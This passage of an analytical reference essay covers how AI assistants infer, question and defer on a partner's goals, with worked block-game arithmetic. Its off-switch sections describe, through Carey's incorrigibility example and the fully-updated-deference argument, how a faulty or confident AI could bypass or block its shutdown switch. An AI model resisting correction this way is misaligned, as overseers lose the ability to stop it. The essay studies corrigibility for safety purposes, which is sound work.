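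### When an agent should drop a goal

Philosophers and AI researchers had asked long before this when an agent should give up its own goal. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, proposed that an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be. They also allowed a goal to depend on a reason, so the agent may drop the goal if it stops believing the reason. Without this condition, a partner who misread the card would have to finish RED even after noticing the mistake.

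Researchers who study goal reasoning have built such checks into working systems. In a common design called goal-driven autonomy, the system predicts the result of each action and compares it with what happens. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation, which may lead it to adopt a new goal or give up an old one. An assistant whose working goal is RED might store the reason "the card says RED" with that goal. If the camera later clearly shows that the card says BED, the assistant can use the stored reason to identify the affected goal.

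These rules let an agent change its own goals. They apply easily to an assistant's working goal, which exists only to help the partner. The partner's goal is different, because the assistant may discover that the reason for that goal is false while the partner still believes the reason.

### Who may call a partner's goal poor

One answer is that the assistant may correct a partner's false beliefs but may not override their preferences. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859), with the example of someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, Mill thought a bystander could pull them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, he thought the bystander should warn them and let them decide.

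The test is whether the partner would give up the goal after learning the relevant fact. If they want whatever the card says, they will switch to BED once they see the card properly. But if they say that they know about the card and like RED better, then RED is their preference, and an assistant that built BED anyway would be replacing their goal with its own.

Watching more moves can't show whether the partner misread the card or prefers RED, but pointing to the card can help. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the partner misread it and a 10% chance that they prefer RED. Suppose also that, once the assistant points to the card, a partner who misread it would carry on with RED 5% of the time, and one who prefers RED would do so 95% of the time. If the partner carries on, the probability that they prefer RED rises from 10% to 68%. Pointing to the card is therefore useful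 even when the assistant is fairly sure that the partner is mistaken.

Milli and colleagues' theorem on the autonomy advantage measures success by the person's own preferences. Someone who wants assistants to intervene more can therefore cite it in favour of ignoring careless orders that don't serve those preferences. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. But the theorem doesn't support ignoring the preferences themselves.

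The case for intervention can also look strongest when the assistant's own model is incomplete. If the model lacks a feature, some of the partner's choices will look clearly wrong, as they did in the example whenever the card was red. So when a goal looks poor, the partner may be mistaken or the assistant's model may be incomplete. If the model is incomplete, the assistant should defer.

The risk of serious harm is still a good argument for intervening. If the greenhouse user has forgotten about the heat lamps and the hose is already running, an explanation may come too late. Intervening here is like stopping the man in Mill's bridge example, because the user doesn't want a fire. If the user did want one, the assistant could refuse to help because of the danger to other people. Refusing is a smaller step than pursuing a different goal on the user's behalf, and it doesn't require the assistant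 to know what the user should want.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single true objective for an assistant to recover. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases this objection partly on David Hume's point that facts alone never settle what ought to be. The same recorded choice may express a deep conviction, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding. Spizzirri argues that assistance games avoid the problem only by assuming that people have a utility function. Spizzirri also relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there is no correct ranking of all outcomes for a formula to capture.

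Engineers can reply that an assistant doesn't need a complete ranking. It can keep several objectives and discard only the options that are worse than some alternative on at least one objective and better on none. Spizzirri answers that the assistant must eventually pick one of the remaining options, either by weighting the objectives after all, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. He thinks asking about every decision is impractical at scale.

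This objection is strong against an assistant that overrides preferences, because it claims to know a correct ranking that the partner has missed. The objection is much weaker against an assistant that corrects false beliefs. An assistant needs only a fact to tell someone that the word on the card is BED, and the partner decides whether that fact matters. Asking is also more practical for an assistant with one partner than for a system that decides for millions of people.

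Spizzirri accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and the block game fits that description well. He worries about systems that keep pursuing an objective after it has stopped responding to the people and circumstances it came from. An assistant that manages someone's money or medical care for years is closer to that case. It might keep pursuing a goal that was sensible when the person stated it but that they would no longer choose.

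## Choosing what to do while the goal is in doubt

An assistant usually has to choose what to do before it knows for certain what its partner's goal is, or whether that goal is a good one. It can act on the likeliest goal, do something that serves several possible goals, ask, wait, or pursue a default goal, meaning a harmless one it uses when it has no goal it can trust. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) treats a similar set of choices (act, ask, monitor, defer or refrain) as one decision. Ferreira argues that the abilities of current AI agents mostly concern how to carry out a task, and don't settle whether a situation calls for action. The paper reports no experiments, but simple arithmetic is enough to compare the options in a small case.

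### One decision, worked through

Suppose H is already on E, and E is on R. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.60 to MOTHER, 0.25 to FATHER and 0.15 to "other", which covers every word not on the list. The points below are invented and measure how much each response helps or hinders the partner.

Committing to MOTHER earns 10 if the guess is right. It loses 10 if the word is FATHER, because someone has to remove M and O, and 20 if the partner wants something else and has to dismantle the stack. Adding only T earns 4 for either listed word and nothing for any other. Asking a question loses 1 for the interruption but then lets the assistant earn the full 10, unless the partner answers "neither".

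| Response | MOTHER (0.60) | FATHER (0.25) | Other (0.15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to MOTHER | 10 | −10 | −20 | 0.5 |
| Add T | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | −1 | 7.5 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting on the most likely goal is barely better than passing, although the assistant thinks that goal has a 60% chance of being right. If the designer deletes "other" and rescales the rest, the belief becomes 0.71 in MOTHER and 0.29 in FATHER. Committing to MOTHER is then worth 4.1 points and adding T 4.0. Asking is still the best option at 9.0, so the deletion does no harm while the assistant can ask. If it can't ask, it commits to MOTHER, which gives up 2.9 points when judged by the original belief.

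The same points determine how sure the assistant has to be before it commits to MOTHER. If its belief in MOTHER rises while its beliefs in FATHER and "other" stay in a ratio of five to three, committing becomes better than adding T when the belief in MOTHER reaches 0.73, and better than asking when it reaches 0.95.

Asking is also fairly robust to bad answers. If the partner names the wrong one of the two words with probability e, and the assistant follows the answer, asking is worth

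0.85 × (10 − 20e) − 1 = 7.5 − 17e

This stays above 3.4, the value of adding T, until the partner gives the wrong word about 24% of the time.

### Waiting, and why it can do harm

If the partner's next move reveals the word and leaves h points of help to give, waiting is worth 0.85h, which beats adding T when h is above 4. But a partner who wants either listed word will put T on H next, and that move reveals nothing. The assistant may as well add T itself and then watch what goes on top. The figure of 3.4 for adding T understates its value because it leaves out any help the assistant gives afterward.

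Passing scores 0 in the table only because the assistant's gripper is empty. Suppose the assistant is holding A, as it was in some of the failed games of 2019, and that keeping a block the partner needs loses them 10 points. FATHER contains an A, MOTHER doesn't, and we can assume that half of the other words do. The partner needs A with probability 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325, so passing has an expected score of −3.25.

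A pass can also mislead the partner, who can't tell whether the assistant is unsure, has found no plan or thinks the word is finished. Ferreira wants systems to keep a record of when and why they hold back. A visible signal such as "not sure yet" would do this in the block game, and would take less of the partner's attention than a question would.

### Choosing a default goal

Freedman and colleagues distinguished two fallbacks for when their assistant has no plan, a default action and a default goal. Passing is a default action, and it is the same whatever the assistant is holding. "Hold no blocks" is a default goal, so the planner works out how to reach it from the current state. If the gripper is already empty, the assistant does nothing.

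That goal still leaves open where to put the block. In the small game, suppose the assistant has picked up R from the top of B when it loses confidence in its working goal. The candidates are BED, RAT and RED, but the partner might want BAT, which isn't on the list. This is how many actions each choice leaves for the partner:

| Where R goes | BED | RAT | RED | BAT (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
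| On the table | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Back on B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| On A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| On E | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Putting R on the table is the safer default because it is the only placement that never leaves more than two actions to do. Putting R on A is better for the listed words, since it finishes RAT and makes none of the others harder than the table does. But it gets in the way of BAT, and the assistant needs a default goal mainly when it has stopped trusting its list. A good default goal should therefore require little extra work from partners whose goals the designer never thought of. The assistant should be able to reach it from any state it might get into, and shouldn't compute it from the belief it has just stopped trusting.

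*NOPA*, a 2023 system for a simulated household helper, uses a different fallback and returns unneeded objects to their original positions. In the block game this would put R back on B, which works badly for BED and BAT. The fallback makes more sense in a home, where people remember where they left things. Without it, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home and was slightly less useful.

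### Planning for several goals at once

A cautious planner looks for actions that are acceptable under many goals, so its choice depends on how it defines "acceptable". The strictest rule compares actions only by their worst outcomes. In the first table, these are −20 for committing to MOTHER, −1 for asking, and 0 for adding T or passing. A planner following this rule will not ask, even though asking is worth 7.5 on average and loses at most one point. It also has no reason to prefer helping with T to doing nothing.

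A milder rule compares each response with the best one in the same column and minimises the largest shortfall. Asking falls short by at most 1, adding T by 6, passing by 10 and committing to MOTHER by 20, so this rule selects asking. Neither rule uses the probabilities, so a badly calibrated belief doesn't affect the result, but both rules give up as much help when the assistant is 99% sure as when it is 60% sure.

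*NOPA* keeps the probabilities. A neural network proposes 20 goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. The helper drops proposals that don't fit the person's next action and draws new ones when none are left or the predictions run out. It then scores every condition e that appears in the predictions or the proposed goals, such as a plate being on the kitchen table:

V(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_M(e) − L_H(e), 0) − w_c · L_H(e) − w_m · (extra change to the home)

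Here p(e) is the share of proposals that include e, L_M(e) is the number of steps the person would need to bring e about, L_H(e) is the number the helper would need, and the w terms are weights. The last term measures how much further the home would be from its starting state.

Suppose the person would need 12 steps and the helper 4, the first two weights are both 1, and the change to the home is negligible. If 15 of the 20 proposals include the condition, it scores 0.75 × 8 − 4 = 2. If only eight do, it scores −0.8. A condition that already holds takes no steps and scores 0, so the helper stays idle when everything else scores below 0. If the helper knows that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it can hand the person the plates.

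In 100 test tasks in two unfamiliar apartments, *NOPA* saved more time than a helper that acted on the most likely goal. The ranking was the same when ten people controlled the main character. A helper that looked for steps useful to any goal, without inferring what the person wanted, saved little time, so caution without inference gives up much of the help. Caution also leaves some of the work to the person, who still has to carry the plates to the table.

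The score penalises changes to the home in general and has no term for harm to a rival goal, so it can't distinguish losing 10 points under FATHER from losing 20 under "other". The test tasks also came from the same five types the network had trained on, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, so the helper never faced a person with an unfamiliar kind of goal.

### When a question is worth the interruption

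BALI, the cooking robot that combines speech with observed actions, has an explicit rule for asking. Ghose and colleagues made the cost of a question high just after the previous one and let it fall steadily with time:

C(t) = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · t / T, for the first T steps, and C_min after that

Here t is the number of steps since the last question. The robot asks when its uncertainty exceeds the cost, scaled by the number of candidate goals n:

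−Σ p(g) · log p(g) > C(t) · log n

The left side is the entropy of the belief, which is zero when the robot is certain and log n when all n candidates are equally likely. The belief of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has an entropy of 0.94, or 85% of the maximum for three candidates. If C falls from 1 to 0.3 over five steps, it is 0.86 one step after a question and 0.72 after two, so the robot can ask again after two steps.

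According to the abstract, BALI weighs the expected information from an answer against the interruption, but its rule uses only the current uncertainty. If MOTHER and FATHER are equally likely and T isn't on H yet, entropy is at its maximum, but the next useful move is the same for both words, so the question can wait. If the assistant is 97% sure of MOTHER and a mistake would ruin an hour's work, entropy is low, but the question is still worth asking. A rule based on pay-offs, like the one in the first table, handles both cases, but someone has to supply the pay-offs.

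BALI uses expected information only to choose which question to ask. It picks the question expected to reduce entropy most and, for simplicity, treats all answers as equally likely. That assumption can favour poor questions. Suppose there are ten equally likely dishes and only one of them is warm. Asking "warm or chilled?" reduces entropy by 0.33 on average, because the answer will usually be "chilled". BALI would calculate a reduction of 1.20, because it gives each answer a probability of one half.

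The benefit of asking also depends on how well the robot can use the answer. When BALI had the list of 30 recipes, questions raised the accuracy of its top guess only from 62.5% to 64.0% and prevented about 0.3 mistakes per session. When it also had many stored ways of cooking each recipe, questions raised accuracy from 68.4% to 95.0%, with an average of 1.23 questions per session. The stored cooking methods gave it both a more precise link between answers and dishes and a trained classifier for guessing the dish, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

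### Language models that guess

Ghose and colleagues also tested language models. At each step, the model received the cook's stated preferences, some brief context and a list of possible actions, and had to return one action. Its instructions gave it no way to ask questions, so it had to guess. Without the list of recipes, Phi-4-mini, a small model, made 13.1 mistakes per session and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger one, made 11.4. With the list, both made about 6.2. Knowing the possible goals therefore reduced mistakes much more than using a larger model did, at least for these two models from 2025.

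A formula determined when BALI asked questions, so its results are little evidence of whether a language model would recognise for itself that it should ask. Sikes and Sreedharan's 2026 tests have the same limitation, because their instructions settled whether the models should ask. A fairer test would give a current model an underspecified task, let it either ask or proceed, and penalise both needless questions and wrong guesses.

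### The off-switch game

An assistant that asks gives its partner a chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about the goal gives a system a reason to preserve that chance. They modelled a robot considering an action that has value U to a person, where only the person knows U. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

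A rational person lets the robot continue exactly when U is at least 0. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) } ≥ 0

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Neither can be negative. Both are positive if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, so waiting is then strictly the best choice.

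For committing to MOTHER, the first term is 0.60 × 10 = 6 and the second is 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, so Δ is 5.5. Without "other", the terms are 7.1 and 2.9, and Δ falls to 2.9. An assistant with a closed list therefore has about half as much reason to let its partner stop it.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning were to hit the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed. For people who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and derived

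Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the probability of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions reflect their interests, and unattractive when the robot is nearly certain and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) doesn't assume a bell curve. It covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

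### Mistaken answers and private information

A robot that is already confident can lose its reason to wait because of very rare human errors. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will reject the hotel in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

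0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The block assistant is much less sure, so the same calculation gives 6 − 11.5ε for waiting and 0.5 for acting. It should therefore wait unless its partner is wrong more than about 48% of the time.

Neth also points out that deferring differs from learning. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob may be willing to hear her answer but will book the hotel whatever she says. Some decision rules would even lead a robot to avoid the answer. A worst-case planner in the block game would avoid asking, because its partner might name the wrong word, which could result in −11, while adding T can't lose anything.

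Neth accepts that a robot shouldn't defer to answers that are likely to be wrong, provided the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the person's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over preferences is presumably just as hard.

Even a person who never makes mistakes may not know what the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and each version is equally likely to be on the user's computer. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the user knows which version is running. These are the pay-offs from running the code:

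| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new version, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. That earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because running old code on the wrong system does little damage.

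If the assistant could say which code it had, the user could approve only the two good combinations and earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. But in some games, giving the person more of that information, but not all of it, makes the best assistant defer less often. Their model also assumes that asking for human feedback doesn't lower the payoff. In the hotel example, deferring gains at most 0.5, so if asking lowered the payoff by more than that, the assistant would have no incentive to defer even if Alice were never wrong.

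*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent in an assistance game is sure to shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better, and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Both are hard to guarantee when the person can misread a card.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) dropped the assumption that the designers got the robot's reward model right. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original form of the assistance game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows θ. A programming error changes the minus sign to a plus in 10% of cases.

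A robot with the error values the risky path at 2 or more whatever θ is, so it takes that path regardless of its orders. If θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases, the human loses 50. Across all cases, that is an average loss of 2.5, more than anyone can ever gain in the game. An off switch on the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it under any value of θ. A wrong prior can have the same effect.

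Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch helps. The human can order the safe path, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This yields 1 from sound robots and 0 from faulty ones, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can find a way. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. Carey also considers giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would expect to receive after reaching the switch. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward, and fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

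The block assistant can get into the same position without a programming error. Suppose its list contains only MOTHER and FATHER, so adding T looks useful under every goal it considers. If the partner says "stop", the assistant can only treat this as a slip. Now suppose the list also has an "other" entry with a prior of 0.15, under which adding T loses the partner 4 points. If a partner says "stop" with probability 0.9 when they want an unlisted word and 0.01 when they want a listed one, hearing "stop" raises the assistant's belief in "other" to 0.94. The expected value of adding T is then −3.5, so the assistant has a reason to obey.

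This protects against a missing word, but the assistant still relies on its designers' estimates of how partners behave and how serious mistakes are. Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should obey at first while it checks its own model, but this has a similar limit. Carey objects that a system which allows for some kinds of modelling error can still resist correction when it has another kind. He argues that designers should make shutdown depend on one small, verified part of the program, not on the whole prior and reward model being right.

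*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, rewrite its own rewards or cause a catastrophe. The paper gives the agent several objectives in strict order, with the safety objectives first. In the block game, the assistant would first rule out moves that stop its partner from correcting it, then compare how helpful the remaining moves are. Because no amount of help can make up for even a small loss on a higher objective, an overcautious safety objective could leave the partner with little help.

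### After the assistant has learned all it can

A separate objection applies even if the program contains no errors. An assistant that accepts correction because its partner knows something it doesn't loses that reason once it learns what the partner knows. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.98 to MOTHER and 0.01 each to FATHER and "other", and its partner gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. Committing to MOTHER without waiting is then worth 9.5, and waiting for approval is worth 9.3.

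An assistant that expects to learn more may resist even earlier. With the original belief of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, it could block the off switch, watch until it was sure of the word, and build MOTHER only if that was right. This would earn 6.0 on average, while waiting for a partner who is wrong 5% of the time earns 5.4. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, but they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

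Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which aimed it at the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post describes an imaginary AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. While the AI is uncertain about what people want, it has good reason to ask them, but once it knows the colour, it has no reason to let them stop it.

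Defenders of assistance games can reply that the paperclip AI has a bad prior, since it assigns zero probability to people not wanting paperclips. If the true goal is among the candidates and the observation model is sound, an assistant that has learned everything will be right about the goal, and stopping it would be a mistake. This is a fair reply to the claim that learning itself is the problem, but it doesn't restore the off switch as a safeguard, because people want an off switch mainly in case the prior is wrong. When the prior is wrong, more evidence can make the assistant more confident in whichever wrong goal fits the evidence best, as Berk's theorem describes.

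An assistant that is still uncertain can lose its incentive to defer because it expects to learn more, as in the example where it blocks the switch at a belief of 0.60. This weakens another reply, that the incentive will last because real assistants will remain uncertain for a long time. The example assumes that watching loses the partner no points and eventually reveals the word for certain. If watching lost the partner more than about 0.6 points, for instance because they had to build most of the word by themselves, the assistant would do better to leave the switch alone and wait for their verdict.

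## Testing whether a system can tell that its inferred goal is wrong

An assistant asks, waits or leaves its off switch alone only if it has enough doubt about the goal, so a tester needs to check whether it has that doubt when the goal is wrong. Accuracy, the usual measure in goal recognition, can't show this if the system's list of candidate goals always includes the true one.

### Why accuracy on a closed list isn't enough

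Suppose two assistants each play 100 games in which the partner's word is on the list. The first always names a word and is right in 90 games. The second makes the same guesses, except that it answers "none of these" when every word fits badly. It gives that answer in ten games with clumsy partners, and its guess would have been right in six of them, so its accuracy is 84%. Both assistants then play 100 games in which the partner wants an unlisted word. The first is wrong every time, while the second answers "none of these" in, say, 80 games. A closed-list test includes only the first set of games, so it ranks the first assistant higher and gives the designer of the second a reason to remove the "none of these" answer.

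A system can also score high accuracy without choosing between goals. Gusmão and colleagues count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for the top score, so a system that always named every candidate goal would be 100% accurate. Given a tenth of the actions in block-stacking problems, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the older method based on unavoidable actions. But the model named 6.6 goals on average, while the older method named 1.3. On precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named, the model scored 20% and the older method 38%.

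Precision still can't show whether a system would notice a missing goal. Gusmão and colleagues' prompt requires the scores to add up to 1, so the model has no way to reject the whole list. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no goal, but this wasn't a sign of good judgement. In one case it declared the observed actions impossible when some actions were just missing from the record. A tester has to distinguish a justified "none of these" from a failure to answer.

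### Measuring misplaced confidence

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, used three measures besides accuracy to test how well a system infers where a person or vehicle is going. The first is the Brier score, which compares the belief with the truth at each of T moments:

Brier = (1/T) · Σ (b_t(g) − y(g))², summed over every moment t and candidate g

Here b_t(g) is the belief in goal g at moment t, and y(g) is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Suppose the partner wants BED. One assistant gives 0.40 to BED, 0.50 to RAT and 0.10 to RED, and another gives 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Their scores are

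Hedged: (0.40 − 1)² + 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.62

Confident: (0.03 − 1)² + 0.95² + 0.02² = 1.84

Both assistants rank RAT first, so accuracy treats them as equally bad. The Brier score is three times as high for the confident one.

For the second measure, Anschel and Keren average the probability the system gives the true goal over the 10% of moments at which that probability is lowest. A value near zero means that the system sometimes nearly rules out the true goal, even if it does well on average. The third measure is the confident-and-wrong rate, the share of moments at which the system gives a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92.

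If the true goal isn't on the list, the second measure is zero for every closed-list system, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The confident-and-wrong rate still works, and so does the Brier score if the tester counts "other" as the correct answer. A system with three candidates and no "other" entry then scores 1.33 at best.

### Predicting which exit a driver will take

Anschel and Keren's method, Waypoint Recognition with Diffusion (WoRD), learns from recorded journeys. During training, a neural network learns to remove random noise from recorded paths, until it can turn pure noise into a plausible path to a given destination. For each candidate destination, WoRD generates 50 paths and steers them towards the positions observed so far. It then estimates the likelihood of those positions by averaging over the paths:

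P(O | g) ≈ (1/50) · Σ P(O | path)

Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief. Each update starts from the previous paths instead of from pure noise, so it takes only about 7–12 milliseconds.

One test used recordings of vehicles at German roundabouts. Drivers follow the same arc until they turn off, so a good recogniser should treat several exits as possible until then. Anschel and Keren always tested on a roundabout that was not in the training data. They compared WoRD with a classifier, a neural network trained to name the destination directly. They also tested a filter-based recogniser that tracks one bell curve per destination, a particle filter that tracks many weighted guesses, and a slower diffusion method that uses WoRD's own network.

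| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Belief in true exit, worst 10% | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-based recogniser | 53.1% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 29.8% |
| Particle filter | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.7% |
| Trained classifier | 63.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4% |
| Slower diffusion method | 64.9% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22.4% |
| WoRD | 71.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1% |

The classifier was about as accurate as the particle filter but was confident and wrong nearly twice as often. Anschel and Keren attribute this to its training, which rewards the classifier for putting all its probability on the recorded exit, even when the car is still on the shared arc.

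However, these figures can't all be right under the paper's own definitions. A classifier with an accuracy of 63.4% is wrong 36.6% of the time, so it can't be confidently wrong more often than that. WoRD's results have a similar problem. Whenever it gives a wrong exit a probability of at least 0.92, the true exit gets at most 0.08. If that happens at 14.1% of moments, the average probability of the true exit over the worst 10% can't exceed 0.08, but the paper reports 0.34. It doesn't explain either discrepancy, though the researchers may have calculated the measures over different sets of moments. WoRD comes first on all four measures, which gives some support to the ranking, but 14.1% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it will be confidently wrong.

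### Removing the true goal

Anschel and Keren also tested what happens when every candidate is wrong. In a toy simulation, a robot starts at the bottom of a square area and drives around an obstacle to one of two goals. In each of 200 episodes, they removed the robot's actual goal from the list, leaving the other goal and two extra candidates away from the robot's path. They recorded how much probability each method gave its top candidate at the end. They couldn't include the classifier because it can only choose among the goals it was trained on.

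| Method | Mean top confidence | Episodes at 0.9 or above | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-based recogniser | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Simple rule using distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% | 0.04 |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% | 0.45 |
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% | 0.58 |

The filter-based recogniser ended every episode certain of a goal that the robot didn't have. WoRD was less certain, but its mean top confidence fell only from 0.91 when both real goals were on the list to about 0.80 when the true one was removed. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the 0.91 may include early moments when the path was still ambiguous. Complete uncertainty among three candidates would mean a top confidence of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10, so Anschel and Keren are generous in saying that WoRD "degrades toward uncertainty". Somebody who saw a confidence of 0.80 would have little reason to suspect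 that the true goal was missing.

WoRD's mean is also almost the same as the particle filter's, but WoRD makes far fewer extreme errors. How much this helps depends on the threshold at which the assistant acts. An assistant that commits at 0.9 would pursue a wrong goal in 3% of these episodes with WoRD and in 38% with the particle filter. But in the earlier choice between MOTHER and FATHER, an assistant that couldn't ask was ready to commit at 0.73. Since WoRD's mean is 0.80 and only 3% of its episodes ended at 0.9 or above, more than a third must have ended above 0.73.

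Anschel and Keren say WoRD is less confident because it weights each candidate by how well the learned paths explain the motion, so no candidate gets high confidence if none fits. But WoRD then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which hides a poor fit here as it did in the block game. WoRD's steering step may explain the lower confidence better. It bends the paths for every candidate towards the observed positions, so several wrong candidates can fit about equally well and none gets much more weight than the others.

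The likelihoods before rescaling might be a clearer warning sign. A designer could record the highest likelihood in each episode where the true goal is on the list, then have the system raise an alarm when the highest likelihood in a new episode is unusually low by comparison. Steering could make this alarm less reliable too, since it improves the fit of wrong goals.

### Adding goals that nobody is pursuing

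A longer list of candidates might omit fewer real goals. To test the effect of lengthening the list, Anschel and Keren kept both real goals in the toy world and added distractors, which are candidates away from the paths to either goal.

| Candidates | Accuracy | WoRD's mean top confidence | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real goals | 93% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 2 real goals and 2 distractors | 82% | 0.63 | 24% |
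| 2 real goals and 6 distractors | 75% | 0.60 | 30% |

They consider it an advantage that WoRD's confidence fell along with its accuracy, because a planner that uses the belief can then be more careful. But the mean doesn't show a large rise in confident errors. The rates in the last column again exceed the maximum possible given the accuracy, which is 18% with two distractors and 25% with six. Even if the true rate with six distractors were 25%, every error would be confident, and WoRD's mean confidence when it was right could be at most 0.49. WoRD would then be more confident when wrong than when right, which would badly mislead a planner.

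### One test for each kind of error

The removed-goal test covers only one of the six ways a goal can be invalid. The following procedure, which is original to this reference, adapts that test to the block game and adds a test for each of the other five.

| What is wrong with the goal | What to vary | What to measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief favours the wrong candidate | How long the partner's moves fit two listed words | Brier score, worst 10%, confident-and-wrong rate | Words given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, even early in the game |
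| The true goal is not on the list | Whether the list includes the partner's word | Detections, false alarms, moves before detection | The assistant stops building listed words soon after the moves stop fitting them, and rarely does so otherwise |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | Missing letters, and likely words that conflict | Impossible goals caught, needed blocks left in the gripper | The assistant identifies the conflict and puts down any block it holds |
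| The evidence came from something else | Camera errors, irrelevant moves, the assistant's own moves | Change in belief after each | Its own moves don't count as evidence, and the partner's next few moves correct the other errors |
| The partner has changed their mind | When the partner switches, and slips without a switch | Moves until the new word leads, false switches | It notices sooner than a fixed-goal model, with few extra false switches |
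| The goal doesn't serve the partner | Whether a partner building RED misread the card or prefers RED | How often the assistant mentions the card, and what it does next | It mentions the card once and then helps with the word the partner chooses |

The tester should run the missing-goal test twice with the same moves, once with the partner's word on the list and once without it. If the partner builds BAT, the list is BED, RAT, RED and BAT in one run and BED, RAT and RED in the other. Any difference in the assistant's behaviour then comes from the list. The test also needs partners who want a listed word but make mistakes, or an assistant could pass by giving up whenever a move is unexpected. If the partner wants OTHER but the list has MOTHER instead, the tester should start counting moves when the partner stops, since no earlier move reveals the problem.

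Tests need to report detection and false alarm rates separately because missing goals may be rare in practice. Suppose an assistant detects 90% of missing goals and raises a false alarm in 10% of other games. If half of the test games have a missing goal, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one game in twenty has a missing goal, 1,000 games produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 32% of its alarms are correct.

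The tester should also choose the pass marks before the first game and run enough games to support them. Showing with 95% confidence that an assistant commits to an unlisted goal in fewer than 1% of games requires about 300 games in which it never does so.

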